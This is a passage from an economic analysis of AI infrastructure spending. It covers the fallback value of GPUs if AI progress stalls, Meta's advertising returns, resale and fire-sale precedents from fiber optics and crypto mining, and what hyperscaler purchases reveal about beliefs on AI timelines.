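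The owner also needs a way to reach customers. A company with a cloud business can sell directly to thousands of them, whereas one without it would probably rent to a cloud company. Jassy said in October that a cloud provider's operating margin is about 35 percentage points lower on capacity from neoclouds than on data centers it leases for the long term. He was praising Amazon's approach, but if he is roughly right, cloud companies would drop this expensive capacity first when demand fell.

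### Whether cheaper AI needs fewer chips

The cost of AI is falling so quickly that some chips might sit idle even as the number of users grows. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

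Suppose that the whole 13-fold drop came from using less chip time. People would then have to use 13 times as much AI of the same quality each year to keep the same number of chips busy. If use grew only fivefold, 62 percent of the chips would be idle. If it grew 17-fold, the owners would need 31 percent more. (Part of the drop comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, so the real threshold is lower.)

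The number of tokens processed by Bedrock, the AWS service that runs AI models for customers, grew nearly 17-fold in the year to September 2026. Spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies grew nearly sevenfold. If other customers' spending grew at the same rate, average revenue per token fell by about 60 percent.

That is far less than 13-fold, probably in large part because customers spent the savings on better models and longer tasks. On this evidence, cheaper AI has so far increased the demand for chips.

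The effect could reverse if models stopped improving. Engineers could still make today's capabilities cheaper by shrinking models and writing better software, but customers would have no better model to upgrade to. Demand for chips would then depend entirely on new users and more use by existing ones. Chip owners would fare better if efficiency stopped improving too, because each answer would keep needing as much computing as it does now.

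Microsoft's results suggest use still has room to grow. Daily users of its Copilot assistant rose nearly 50 percent in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, and use of paid credits for agents on GitHub, its programming site, more than doubled. But these products improved over that time, so it is unclear how fast use would have grown with unchanged models. Customers are also becoming more careful about cost. Nadella said 90 percent of Copilot queries now use an automatic mode that picks a model for each task by quality, speed and price, which should reduce the computing needed for easy questions.

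OpenAI's revenue, however, was about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly unchanged in two months, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, and customers may have moved to competitors rather than cut back on AI. The growth at AWS and Google Cloud fits that explanation better than a general decline in AI demand, although their figures end in September.

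### Meta considers selling its computing power

Amazon, Microsoft and Google already rent computing to outside customers. Meta built its clusters for its own apps and models, so its attempt to find other uses for them is a more interesting test of fungibility.

On Meta's July 2026 earnings call, Zuckerberg said other companies had made many offers for its computing capacity, at a significant premium over what Meta had paid. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, reports that he confirmed plans for a cloud business but gave few details. Meta had a financial reason to consider one, since it spent $31.1 billion on capex in the second quarter, nearly as much as the $31.9 billion its operations brought in.

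Zuckerberg did not give the price, size or length of any offer. Hardware had also become more expensive, so a company that offered Meta more than its original cost might simply have been offering the current price of the same equipment, with no wait for delivery. The day after Meta's call, Amazon raised its 2026 capex forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion because of higher memory costs.

He still preferred to sell "intelligence", meaning AI services that run on Meta's chips, because he expected a significantly higher profit margin from it than from selling the computing itself. He said it would be "foolish" to sell all of the capacity for a short-term profit. Direct rental was still only a possibility, but Meta had already launched a paid service that lets developers use its Muse Spark model, and more than a million businesses a week were using its AI agents to deal with customers.

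Meta was buying computing at the same time. An analyst asked Zuckerberg on the call why the company rented capacity from others while it was getting offers for its own, and he replied that there was nowhere near enough computing to meet all the demand. In October, Amazon listed Meta among the customers that had signed new AWS agreements since Amazon's previous results. A company this short of computing would give up valuable work of its own by renting out its chips, so the offers show what its capacity could earn in a shortage but are weak evidence of its fallback value.

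Renting out its clusters would protect Meta well if its models fell behind while AI as a whole did well, because a more successful lab could take over the clusters. The two labs would need different software, but much of the hardware is a type both already use. Competitors also took over the data center sites that Microsoft gave up, although before anyone had installed the chips. Renting would protect Meta less if the whole industry disappointed, because other labs would also have spare chips and Meta would have to compete with other owners for tenants.

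### Demand that would survive a halt in progress

Demand for AI combines two kinds that behave very differently, although people often treat it as a single fallback. Standing demand comes from people and businesses that would keep paying for today's models even if no better ones appeared. Progress-dependent demand comes from customers who expect better models, or who are spending money that investors provided because those investors expect better models.

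Demand for AI compute can be standing, as when a programmer pays for a coding agent because it saves time this month, or progress-dependent, as when a lab rents a cluster to train its next model. Many contracts cover both kinds. For example, Anthropic will use its Trainium chips to serve current customers and to train new models, and the announcement doesn't give the split of the five gigawatts between these uses.

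OpenAI's finances show why the difference matters to the companies that rent it capacity. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than the company's revenue. The two gigawatts that OpenAI has reserved at AWS would cost about $17 billion a year at the capital cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's campus. Trainium is probably cheaper than Nvidia's chips, which would lower that figure, but OpenAI also has other suppliers to pay. It can meet these commitments if its revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding its losses, and a halt in AI progress would threaten both.

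A halt would help the labs pay their bills, because they could stop spending money on training ever larger models and might become profitable. But it would also leave their training clusters idle, and labs that adapted better to slower progress would need fewer chips.

Cloud companies also forecast much more demand than exists today. Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would take its annual revenue from $184 billion to over $360 billion. Jassy attributes part of the expected growth to businesses that have only begun to use inference, and some of them could adopt today's models without waiting for better ones. Such adoption is the most plausible source of growth after a halt, but nobody outside Amazon can tell how much of the 40 percent it represents.

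In July, Susan Li made the related claim that Meta could serve valuable AI products to its 3.6 billion users and millions of businesses whether or not its models were at the frontier. Her claim covers a future in which Meta lags behind competitors that are still advancing and that it can learn from, but not one in which frontier models stop improving. On the same call, Zuckerberg said that new AI capabilities arrive every year or so and make new kinds of products possible. The personal agents he expects billions of people to use had not yet launched.

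It is easy to mistakenly count progress-dependent demand as a fallback in a financial model. Suppose a lab rents the whole 200-megawatt campus for $2 billion a year, and the owner thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI progress will stall. If it does, the lab would leave, and the owner could rent out only half the accelerator-hours, at 50 cents each, for $184 million a year. The expected rent is 0.7 × $2 billion + 0.3 × $184 million, or about $1.46 billion, which covers most of the $1.7 billion annual capital cost.

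But the owner needs a fallback only if progress stalls, and the rent would then be $184 million. That would pay for the electricity and about 7 percent of the annual capital cost, or less if staff and repairs were included. The 50-cent price and the half-empty campus are assumptions, and strong existing demand could make both price and occupancy much higher. The $2 billion lease would not help, whatever its size, because the lab would pay it only if progress continued, when the owner would not need another tenant.

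## How much spending the ordinary uses can absorb

Whether a fallback use pays depends on the annual cost of owning the campus. The table lists the inputs for Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus and separates his estimates from assumptions.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | Van Nieuwerburgh |
| Facility and power infrastructure | $2.6 billion | Van Nieuwerburgh |
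| GPUs | 84,240 | 1,170 racks of 72 |
| Cost of capital | 8% a year | Assumption |
| Life of the equipment | 5 years | Assumption |
| Life of everything else | 20 years | Assumption |
| Electricity | $60 per megawatt-hour | Assumption |
| Share of GPU-hours in paid use | 80% | Assumption |

Suppose the owner pays for each asset in equal yearly installments that cover the price and the interest, as with a mortgage. At an interest rate r, the installment for an asset that costs P and lasts n years is P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)<sup>−n</sup>).

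That comes to $1.40 billion a year for the equipment and $0.26 billion for the facility and power infrastructure. Electricity adds $0.11 billion, since drawing 200 megawatts all year uses about 1.75 million megawatt-hours. The total is about $1.77 billion a year. At 80 percent use, the GPUs provide 590 million paid hours a year, so the owner breaks even at $3.00 per GPU-hour, before staff, repairs and taxes. Epoch AI's capital rates give nearly the same figure.

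The life of the equipment and the share of hours in use matter far more than the price of electricity:

| Change to one assumption | Break-even price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|
| No change | $3.00 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $3.18 |
| Capital costs 12% a year | $3.40 |
| Equipment lasts 7 years | $2.45 |
| Equipment lasts 3 years | $4.31 |
| Only half the hours are in paid use | $4.80 |

Rents in late 2026 were above $3.00 an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for Nvidia's B300 on November 28. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, which seems to show the cheapest offer for each chip, listed the B300 at $3.51 in early September and the GB300, the version on Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, at $4.31. Part of the gap may come from a real rise in rents over the autumn. The cheapest offers may also be for capacity that the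 provider can take back at short notice.

At $10.85 per GPU-hour, the campus would take in $6.4 billion a year, enough to cover its purchase price in about 16 months. At $4.31, it would take in $2.5 billion a year, comfortably more than its annual cost. Renting out 84,240 GPUs at once would lower the price, but on these figures an owner looking for tenants in 2026 would have made money. However, these prices reflect a shortage, and a fallback has to work when demand is weak.

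### What advertising would have to earn

A company that sells advertising could use the GPUs for its own ad models. The campus would pay for itself if better ads brought in at least $1.77 billion a year.

Meta's ad revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $238 billion a year, so one campus would have to raise it by 0.75 percent to cover its annual cost. In July, Meta expected its capex for 2026 to be $130 billion to $145 billion. The midpoint, $137.5 billion, would buy 16.8 such campuses. Together they would cost $29.7 billion a year, and ad revenue would have to rise by 12.5 percent to cover that.

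Both sides of that calculation have since grown. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range from $125 billion to $130 billion in July. It raised it again in October, to $135 billion, according to Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026). Third-quarter ad revenue was $63.06 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (2026).

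| | July figures | October figures |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of 2026 capex forecast | $137.5 billion | $140 billion |
| Equivalent number of campuses | 16.8 | 17.1 |
| Yearly cost of those campuses | $29.7 billion | $30.3 billion |
| Ad revenue, yearly rate | $238 billion | $252 billion |
| Lift needed for one campus | 0.75% | 0.70% |
| Lift needed for the year's capex | 12.5% | 12.0% |

Most of the gains that Meta reports from its tests are in conversions, which raise revenue much less, so a revenue lift of 0.7 percent is harder to achieve than those results suggest. Even if an improvement like LLaTTE's is worth $900 million a year, near the top of the range its engineers' estimate allows, it would take two such improvements to justify one campus and more than 30 to justify the year's capex.

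These percentages also understate the required lift, because Meta would spend part of the extra revenue on selling ads, supporting advertisers and handling payments. If it kept 80 cents of each extra dollar after such costs (an assumption), the required lift would rise from 12 to 15 percent.

Most of Meta's revenue growth currently goes into costs. Third-quarter revenue rose by $13.4 billion over a year. Operating income fell, but only because of a $9.89 billion legal charge. Without the charge it would have risen by $2.3 billion, or about 18 cents for each added dollar of revenue. The other 82 cents went to costs, including AI research that has nothing to do with this year's ads, so 18 cents understates the profit on an extra dollar of ad revenue. Still, revenue growth of 26 percent can add little to operating income while a company is spending this heavily.

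Some of that growth would also have come without the new GPUs, and only the part that depends on them counts toward their cost.

### Which part of the capex needs a fallback

The 12 percent figure errs in the other direction because it is calculated as if all of Meta's capex went to AI campuses. Susan Li told analysts on Meta's October 2025 call that three areas would drive the growth in 2026 spending: the superintelligence lab that trains the company's most advanced models, "core AI" for ads and recommendations, and non-AI spending. The lab's needs were growing fastest. She gave no dollar amounts.

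Advertising would need a 6 percent lift to pay for half of the capex, or a 3 percent lift to pay for a quarter. Both are plausible for a business whose ad revenue is growing by 26 percent a year.

But the split also makes the fallback harder. The core AI money already goes to the ordinary use, presumably to the most profitable projects there. If the lab's plans failed, its GPUs would go to ad models whose engineers already had the computing they most wanted, so the return on these extra GPUs could be much lower than the average return on the earlier ones.

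### A further lift every year

The 12 percent would pay for only one year's purchases. In July, analysts expected Meta to spend $210 billion to $215 billion in 2027 and $265 billion in 2028, according to 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026). Meta itself has given no figure for 2027. On the same assumptions, the yearly costs add up like this:

| Year of purchase | Capex | Added yearly cost | Running total |
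|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $140 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| 2027 | $212.5 billion | $46 billion | $76 billion |
| 2028 | $265 billion | $57 billion | $133 billion |

Once all three years' purchases were running, the owner would need $133 billion a year, or 53 percent of Meta's present ad revenue. If ad revenue kept growing by 26 percent a year, it would double in three years, and the new computing would have to produce a little over half of the increase. That is conceivable, but it is a lot to expect from GPUs in a business that also grows for other reasons. Deutsche Bank's analysts called capital spending the central dispute about Meta's shares, and 中财网 reported only faint signs so far of extra income from generative AI on Instagram and Facebook.

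On these assumptions, Meta would also have to replace the 2026 chips after five years just to keep the improvement they had brought.

### The absorption limit

The tests above compare total gains with total costs, so they can hide a loss on the last few campuses. The absorption limit is the amount of capacity beyond which additional spending moved to fallback uses no longer earns back its cost.

Ordinary uses can absorb only so much spending because each extra unit of computing adds less than the one before, as in Zhai and colleagues' formula for recommender systems.

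An invented example shows where the limit could fall. Suppose that switching one campus to ad workloads raises Meta's ad revenue by 2 percent, or $5.0 billion, and that each doubling of the number of campuses adds another 2 percent.

| Campuses moved to ads | Total lift | Added revenue a year | Yearly cost | Added revenue for each new campus in the last step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | $5.0 billion |
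| 2 | 4% | $10.1 billion | $3.5 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 4 | 6% | $15.1 billion | $7.1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 8 | 8% | $20.2 billion | $14.2 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 16 | 10% | $25.2 billion | $28.4 billion | $0.6 billion |

The owner would do better to build about four campuses than eight. All eight together bring in $20.2 billion from ads against a cost of $14.2 billion, but the last four add only $5.0 billion of that revenue and $7.1 billion of the cost. Building the first four costs $33 billion, less than a quarter of Meta's 2026 capex.

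The limit is proportional to the assumed gain. It would be about eight campuses if each doubling added 4 percent, and about two if each added 1 percent. Outsiders can't tell which assumption is closest to the truth, because Meta doesn't publish how much computing its improvements took.

The limit is much higher once the owner has paid for the GPUs, because only the running cost matters, and the electricity is about $105 million a year. In the example, a company that already owned the GPUs would keep moving them to ads until it had moved about 69 campuses' worth. Most of those campuses would be busy but would never earn back their price, so a high rate of use is poor evidence that a purchase paid off.

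### The same test for the whole industry

Gerut quotes a forecast by Melissa Otto, a research head at S&P Global, that capital spending on technology infrastructure will reach $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027. If all of that money bought copies of the 200-megawatt campus, the 2026 purchases would cost $171 billion a year and the 2027 purchases $259 billion a year.

Advertising is far too small to absorb this spending, but cloud computing comes closer. AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together took in $39 billion more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, equivalent to $158 billion a year. That nearly matches the yearly cost of the 2026 purchases, although it must also cover the cloud companies' other costs. As the spending grew, they would need to add more than that every year, and some of their new revenue comes from AI labs that might leave if AI progress stopped.

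Van Nieuwerburgh projects 183 gigawatts of new American data centers by 2032, equivalent to 915 such campuses, at a yearly cost of about $1.6 trillion. In the third quarter of 2026, enterprises worldwide were spending about $670 billion a year on cloud infrastructure. Cheaper equipment could reduce the cost considerably by 2032, but existing uses would still have to grow several times over to fill that many data centers.

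### What it costs to wait

If the fallback uses can't take all the spare capacity at once, an owner can wait for them to grow. In October 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta would use any computing its AI research didn't need for recommendations and ads. If there was still too much, Meta could sell computing or an AI service to outside companies, which he said were asking for it nearly every week. In the "very worst case", he said, Meta would have built a couple of years ahead of its needs and would take "some loss and depreciation" while it grew into the capacity.

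That loss depends almost entirely on whether the buildings already contain chips. In the worked example, an empty building with its power supply costs $0.26 billion a year to hold, and the equipment adds $1.40 billion a year. A two-year wait would therefore cost about $0.5 billion for the empty building, or $3.3 billion for the fully equipped campus, which is 41 percent of the campus's purchase price. Meta's plan to build first and choose the servers later avoids most of this loss, but only for 2028 onward.

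An idle chip wears out slowly, so an owner who leaves one idle for its first two years might recover some of the lost rent by running it two years longer. Those extra years would be its least valuable, because newer chips keep lowering the price of the same work. If the rent for a chip fell by 25 percent a year, the first two years would account for 57 percent of its five-year rent, and two extra years at the end would replace less than a quarter of what the owner had missed.

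### How long chips keep their value

Companies' accounting estimates differ on how fast chips lose value. In January 2025, Amazon cut the accounting life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The same month, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to five and a half years, which reduced its reported depreciation for 2025 by about $2.9 billion. The equipment was similar, so at least one of these estimates was probably wrong.

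Rental prices are better evidence, and they have both fallen and risen. Eugene Cheah's *$2 H100s* (2024) described a fall in the price of an H100 from about $8 an hour in 2023 to about $2 in late 2024. The price fell because supply caught up with AI demand, which was growing fast throughout that period. In mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) put the transaction price at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price at $3.53.

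In November 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive and its finance chief, said that customers were also renewing long leases on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, at up to twice the original price. 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026) notes that Nvidia was already shipping its newer Vera Rubin systems in volume at the time. Kress has a reason to highlight the best renewals, since buyers pay more for chips they expect to last. Still, an owner who kept an H100 through the low prices of 2024 would have benefited from doing so in 2026.

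This is the best support for Zuckerberg's view that a company can grow into its chips. But it comes from a period when demand soon exceeded supply, and a fallback also has to work during a longer slump.

The resale price of a chip is roughly what a buyer expects it to earn over its remaining life, less the cost of running it. The campus's equipment cost about $66,500 per GPU, including each GPU's share of the racks and network. The next table shows what a two-year-old GPU with three years left would be worth to a buyer who already had an empty data hall. It uses the same 8 percent cost of capital and 80 percent utilization as before, and a constant rent for all three years.

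| Rent per GPU-hour | Value of a two-year-old GPU | Share of original cost |
|---|---|---|
| $4.31 | $74,600 | 112% |
| $3.00 | $51,000 | 77% |
| $2.00 | $32,900 | 49% |
| $1.00 | $14,800 | 22% |
| $0.50 | $5,800 | 9% |

Straight-line depreciation over five years would leave 60 percent of the equipment's cost on the books after two years, which would overstate its value at any rent below about $2.40. The value falls faster than rent because electricity costs the same whatever the tenant pays. A buyer would also allow for further falls in rent, and so would offer less than these figures.

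### When every owner needs a buyer at once

A company that bought too many GPUs could sell them to a rival, but if the whole industry had bought too many, its rivals would be selling too.

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny analyzed this problem in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity* (1992). They start from the fact that many assets are useful only within one industry. An airliner, for example, is worth most to another airline, which has the pilots, routes and maintenance crews to use it. When one airline gets into trouble because of its own mistakes, healthy airlines compete to buy its planes, so it gets a good price.

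When a recession hits all airlines, the companies that value the planes most are short of cash and can't easily borrow. The seller then has to turn to outsiders, such as investment firms, which pay less because they have to hire someone to operate the plane or wait for an airline to recover. The price can therefore fall well below what the plane would earn for a capable operator, and a lender who counted on the old price will not get its money back.

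Todd Pulvino tested this with sales of used aircraft in *Do Asset Fire Sales Exist?* (1998). He found that airlines short of money got lower prices than healthier rivals, and that they were more likely to sell to outsiders, especially in a weak market.

The argument applies when outsiders have little use for an asset and its natural buyers run short of money at the same time. AI chips could meet both conditions in a slump. Websites and business databases mostly can't run on accelerators, so a conventional hosting company would be a poor buyer.

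Hyperscalers have large profits from other businesses, which makes them stronger than airlines in a recession. But their position has weakened. Meta's debt rose from $28.8 billion in September 2025 to $83.7 billion in June 2026. Its cash and securities grew by less, so the amount by which they exceeded its debt fell from $15.6 billion to $6.6 billion. In October a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, and the company plans to appeal. Meta could survive a slump in AI, but it might not want to spend its remaining cash on other companies' used GPUs.

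Van Nieuwerburgh also worries that a single event could push many owners to sell. The industry's loans and leases spread the risk among many investors, but all of them depend on demand for AI, the speed of technical change and the credit of a few large tenants.

### Fiber after 2001

The closest precedent is the fiber-optic network that telecommunications companies built in the late 1990s. Many of them planned for internet traffic to double every few months. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko studied the records and found that American traffic was doubling about once a year, which was still very fast but much slower than the companies had built for.

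William Norton, who tracked what networks paid to connect to the rest of the internet, recorded these typical American prices per megabit per second:

| Year | Monthly price |
|---|---|
| 2000 | $675 |
| 2002 | $200 |
| 2004 | $90 |
| 2008 | $12 |

The glut explains only part of the decline in prices. Prices were already falling before it, and new equipment let each fiber carry far more data. That equipment also made the glut worse by adding capacity to cables that were already half empty. More efficient software could worsen a GPU glut in the same way, by letting each GPU do more work.

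Global Crossing, which owned one of the largest networks, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 and listed assets of $22.4 billion. Singapore Technologies Telemedia, a state-backed company, eventually paid $250 million for 61.5 percent of the reorganized business, which implies that all the shares were worth about $400 million. Level 3, a competitor, bought the company in 2011 for about $3 billion, including debt. The two purchase prices don't measure the same assets, because Global Crossing had made acquisitions by then, but even the higher price was less than a seventh of the assets listed in 2002.

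Level 3 also illustrates Shleifer and Vishny's point about buyers. It was a natural buyer of other companies' fiber, but its own shares had lost more than 90 percent of their value. In July 2002 it raised $500 million from three outside investors, including Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, partly to buy weaker competitors. There were still buyers, at prices low enough to attract investors from outside the industry.

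Traffic eventually filled much of the fiber, and video services later depended on it, but the original shareholders and lenders got little of the benefit. The fiber was still usable when demand arrived because buried fiber lasts for decades, and an owner can increase its capacity by changing the equipment at each end. A GPU bought in 2026 would be near the end of its working life in 2031 or 2032, well before a recovery as slow as Global Crossing's would arrive.

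### Mining cards after 2022

Demand for graphics cards has dropped suddenly before. Until September 2022, people earned money by using graphics cards to process transactions on Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency. Ethereum then switched to a method that doesn't need them.

The owners could fall back on mining other cryptocurrencies, which took only a change of software. But Ethereum had been paying miners about 13,000 coins a day, worth roughly $21 million. Ethereum Classic, a leading alternative, paid out coins worth about $0.6 million a day, and this amount didn't grow when more miners arrived, so each new GPU took its share from the others. Although the cards were almost perfectly fungible in the technical sense, the fallback could absorb only a few percent of them at the old income.

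Many miners sold their cards to gamers. Nvidia's RTX 3080 launched at $699 in 2020, and resellers got more than twice that at times in 2021. By late 2022, used ones sold for around $500. The decline began months before Ethereum's switch, as cryptocurrency prices fell and new cards became easier to find.

Used prices never recovered, which is normal for electronics. Nvidia's quarterly gaming revenue fell from $3.6 billion in early 2022 to $1.6 billion that autumn and didn't pass its earlier level until early 2025, when the company was selling newer cards. On GPUTable, the cheapest RTX 3080 rents for 2.7 cents an hour. Electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour would cost about 1.9 cents an hour, leaving the owner about $70 a year from a card in constant use.

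This case is more a glut than a case of distressed buyers, because gamers were not in financial trouble when the miners sold their cards. The comparison may even be too favorable to AI companies, because a gamer can put a single used card into a home computer, but a GB300 rack weighs more than a ton, draws 142 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling, so almost nobody outside the data center industry could use one.

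## Why spending that pays off either way says little about timelines

Mark Zuckerberg has described Meta's spending as sensible on almost any timeline. On Meta's October 2025 earnings call, he noted that some people expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, within a few years, while others think it will take five years, seven years or longer. He gave no estimate of his own. In every case, he recommended building capacity early so that Meta would be ready for "the most optimistic cases".

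If superintelligence came soon, Meta would be well placed to exploit it. If it took longer, the extra capacity would go first to feeds and ads and then to outside customers, and at worst Meta would build more slowly for a while.

If he is right, someone who expects superintelligence in three years and someone who expects it in fifteen would both approve the purchase, and an outsider couldn't tell from the purchase alone which of them runs the company. But fairly small differences in the value of the fallback uses greatly change how much the purchase reveals.

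### The probability that justifies a purchase

Suppose a company can buy some computing at a cost of C. The computing will be worth S if transformative AI arrives while the equipment is still useful, and F, the fallback value, if it doesn't. The company's timeline belief, p, is the probability it gives to that arrival. The expected value of the purchase is pS + (1 − p)F, and the company should buy if this is more than C. When F is less than C, that means buying if

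p > (C − F) ÷ (S − F)

The top of the fraction is the loss if transformative AI doesn't arrive. The bottom is how much more the computing is worth if it does. With a cost of $100 and a payoff of $300, the thresholds are:

| Fallback value | Loss without transformative AI | Probability needed to justify buying |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | None | Any |
| $95 | $5 | 2.4% |
| $60 | $40 | 16.7% |
| $20 | $80 | 28.6% |

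A company would buy at a fallback value of $95 even if it thought transformative AI was very unlikely, but at $20 it would buy only if it thought the chance was better than one in four.

F is an average over all the outcomes without transformative AI, so a bad worst case doesn't necessarily make it low. Say there is a 60 percent chance that the core business absorbs the computing and earns $110, a 25 percent chance that outside customers pay $95, and a 15 percent chance that the company has to wait two years for demand and earns only $60. The average is $98.75, and the threshold is only 0.6 percent. These probabilities are invented, but they show how Zuckerberg could admit to a possible loss and still recommend the purchase to almost everyone.

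A larger payoff also lowers the threshold. If S were $1,000, a company with a $60 fallback would need a probability of only 4.3 percent. The fear of being left behind lowers it too. Zuckerberg told analysts in October 2025 that he wanted to be sure Meta was not underinvesting, according to Newsio's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg defends AI spending*. If a company without the computing would lose $200 of existing business when transformative AI arrived, buying would also prevent that loss, and the threshold for a $60 fallback would drop from 16.7 to 9.1 percent.

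A GPU that lasts five or six years will be worn out or obsolete if superintelligence takes seven, although the building and the grid connection will still be useful. Someone who expects it to take that long should therefore buy today's GPUs only if the fallback uses pay for them. So GPU purchases can be evidence of buyers' beliefs about roughly the next five years at most.

The investor David Cahn says in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* that depreciation makes the case for stockpiling computing "tenuous at best". That is a good argument against storing GPUs until they are needed, but a weaker one against Zuckerberg's plan to use them for ads in the meantime.

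### When the fallback depends on AI progress

F in the formula is what the computing would earn without transformative AI. Today's rents and ad results may overstate F because AI is improving quickly. If progress stopped, some demand for AI services would disappear, and part of the advertising fallback might too. Zuckerberg said in October 2025 that Meta had many ways to improve its recommendation models by incorporating new AI advances. On Meta's July 2026 call, Susan Li said language models were increasingly able to improve ranking and recommendations. If those advances stopped, Meta would keep the gains already made but have fewer new projects for spare GPUs.

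The next table therefore splits the world without transformative AI into two cases. The $100 purchase is worth $300 if transformative AI arrives, $95 if AI makes steady but ordinary progress, and $40 if progress stalls.

| What the company expects | Transformative AI | Steady progress | Stall | Expected value | Buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly steady progress | 5% | 90% | 5% | $102.50 | Yes |
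| Steady progress or a stall | 5% | 50% | 45% | $80.50 | No |
| A breakthrough or a stall | 25% | 15% | 60% | $113.25 | Yes |

The first two companies have the same beliefs about timelines but make opposite decisions because one is much more worried about a stall. The two companies that buy have very different beliefs about timelines.

The objection is partly right. If the fallback uses depend on AI progress, heavy spending does show some optimism about AI. But a buyer can be confident that AI will keep improving and attracting customers without expecting it to become transformative.

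Fast progress can hurt the fallback too, by making the same work cheaper and so lowering what existing GPUs earn.

### What an observer learns from a purchase

An observer who thinks a company's timeline belief is either 5 percent or 30 percent can use the likelihood ratio to judge which is more likely. This ratio is the probability that a company with the 30 percent belief would buy, divided by the probability that a company with the 5 percent belief would.

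If both companies followed the formula exactly and the observer knew every value in it, both would buy with a $95 fallback, so the ratio would be 1 and the observer would learn nothing from a purchase. With a $60 or $20 fallback, only the company with the 30 percent belief would buy, so the observer would know from a purchase which belief the buyer held.

Real companies make mistakes and know things that outsiders don't, so suppose that a company's own estimate of its profit differs from the observer's by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of $30. With a $60 fallback, the observer calculates that a company with a 5 percent belief would lose $28 on average (0.05 × $300 + 0.95 × $60 − $100). It would still buy about 18 percent of the time, because its own estimate would sometimes show a profit. A company with a 30 percent belief would make $32 on average and would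 buy 86 percent of the time, which is 4.9 times as often.

The last column below gives the observer's new probability that the company has the 30 percent belief, starting from even odds.

| Fallback value | Chance of buying with a 5% belief | Chance of buying with a 30% belief | Likelihood ratio | Observer's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | 83% | 99% | 1.2 | 54% |
| $95 | 57% | 97% | 1.7 | 63% |
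| $60 | 18% | 86% | 4.9 | 83% |
| $20 | 1.4% | 55% | 40 | 98% |

If the fallback value is $95, the purchase provides some evidence about timelines. The company with the 5 percent belief expects a profit of only $5, so a small change in its estimate can stop it from buying. A purchase is almost uninformative only when the fallback value is clearly above the cost.

The observer's conclusion also depends on the starting odds. An observer who began with a 10 percent probability that the company had the 30 percent belief would end at 16 percent if the fallback were $95 and 35 percent if it were $60.

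When most companies would buy anyway, a refusal is more informative than a purchase. With a $95 fallback, a company with a 5 percent belief refuses 43 percent of the time and a company with a 30 percent belief only 3 percent, so a refusal is about 14 times as likely from the company with the lower belief. But an observer would first have to check that the refusing company's fallback was as good as everyone else's, since a phone maker with no cloud or ad business might refuse for reasons unrelated to timelines.

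Purchases by different hyperscalers are not independent evidence, because the companies read the same forecasts, buy from the same suppliers and watch each other closely. If five purchases were independent and each had a ratio of 1.7, the combined ratio would be about 14. But if the companies all overestimate the fallback for the same reason, five purchases may be little more evidence than one.

### What the amount spent adds

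Companies also choose how much to buy, and one that spends $175 billion might seem more confident that transformative AI is coming soon than one that spends $50 billion. To see how far this inference holds, suppose that every dollar returns $3 if transformative AI comes soon. If it doesn't, the next dollar returns 1.2 − 0.004Q dollars, where Q is the amount already spent in billions of dollars. The first dollar then returns $1.20, and the return falls to $1 at $50 billion, the absorption limit in this example.

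A company should keep spending until the expected return on the next dollar is $1:

3p + (1 − p)(1.2 − 0.004Q) = 1

| Timeline belief | Spending | Fallback return on the last dollar | Overall result without transformative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50 billion | $1.00 | $5 billion profit |
| 5% | $76 billion | $0.89 | $4 billion profit |
| 20% | $175 billion | $0.50 | $26 billion loss |

Here, the amount spent does indicate how strong the belief is. A 5 percent belief raises spending by about half, and a 20 percent belief more than triples it. An observer who knew the fallback return on the last dollar could use the threshold formula to calculate the belief.

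Saying that spending "would pay off anyway" could mean that it pays off as a whole or that the last dollars spent do too. In the example, the company with the 5 percent belief makes money overall even if transformative AI never comes. But the last $26 billion it spends would return only about $25 billion in fallback uses, and it spends that money because of its belief. An investment program is therefore uninformative about timelines only if its last dollars would also pay off in ordinary uses.

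Outsiders don't know the fallback return. A company that gives transformative AI no chance would also spend $76 billion if its ordinary uses were slightly better, so that its first dollar returned $1.305 instead of $1.20. An observer would have to know the fallback return to within a few cents on the dollar to tell this company apart from the one with the 5 percent belief.

Nobody outside Meta can estimate its returns that precisely. Economists call this an identification problem. Two explanations predict the same observation, so observing it doesn't show which is correct.

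Other unknowns cause the same trouble:

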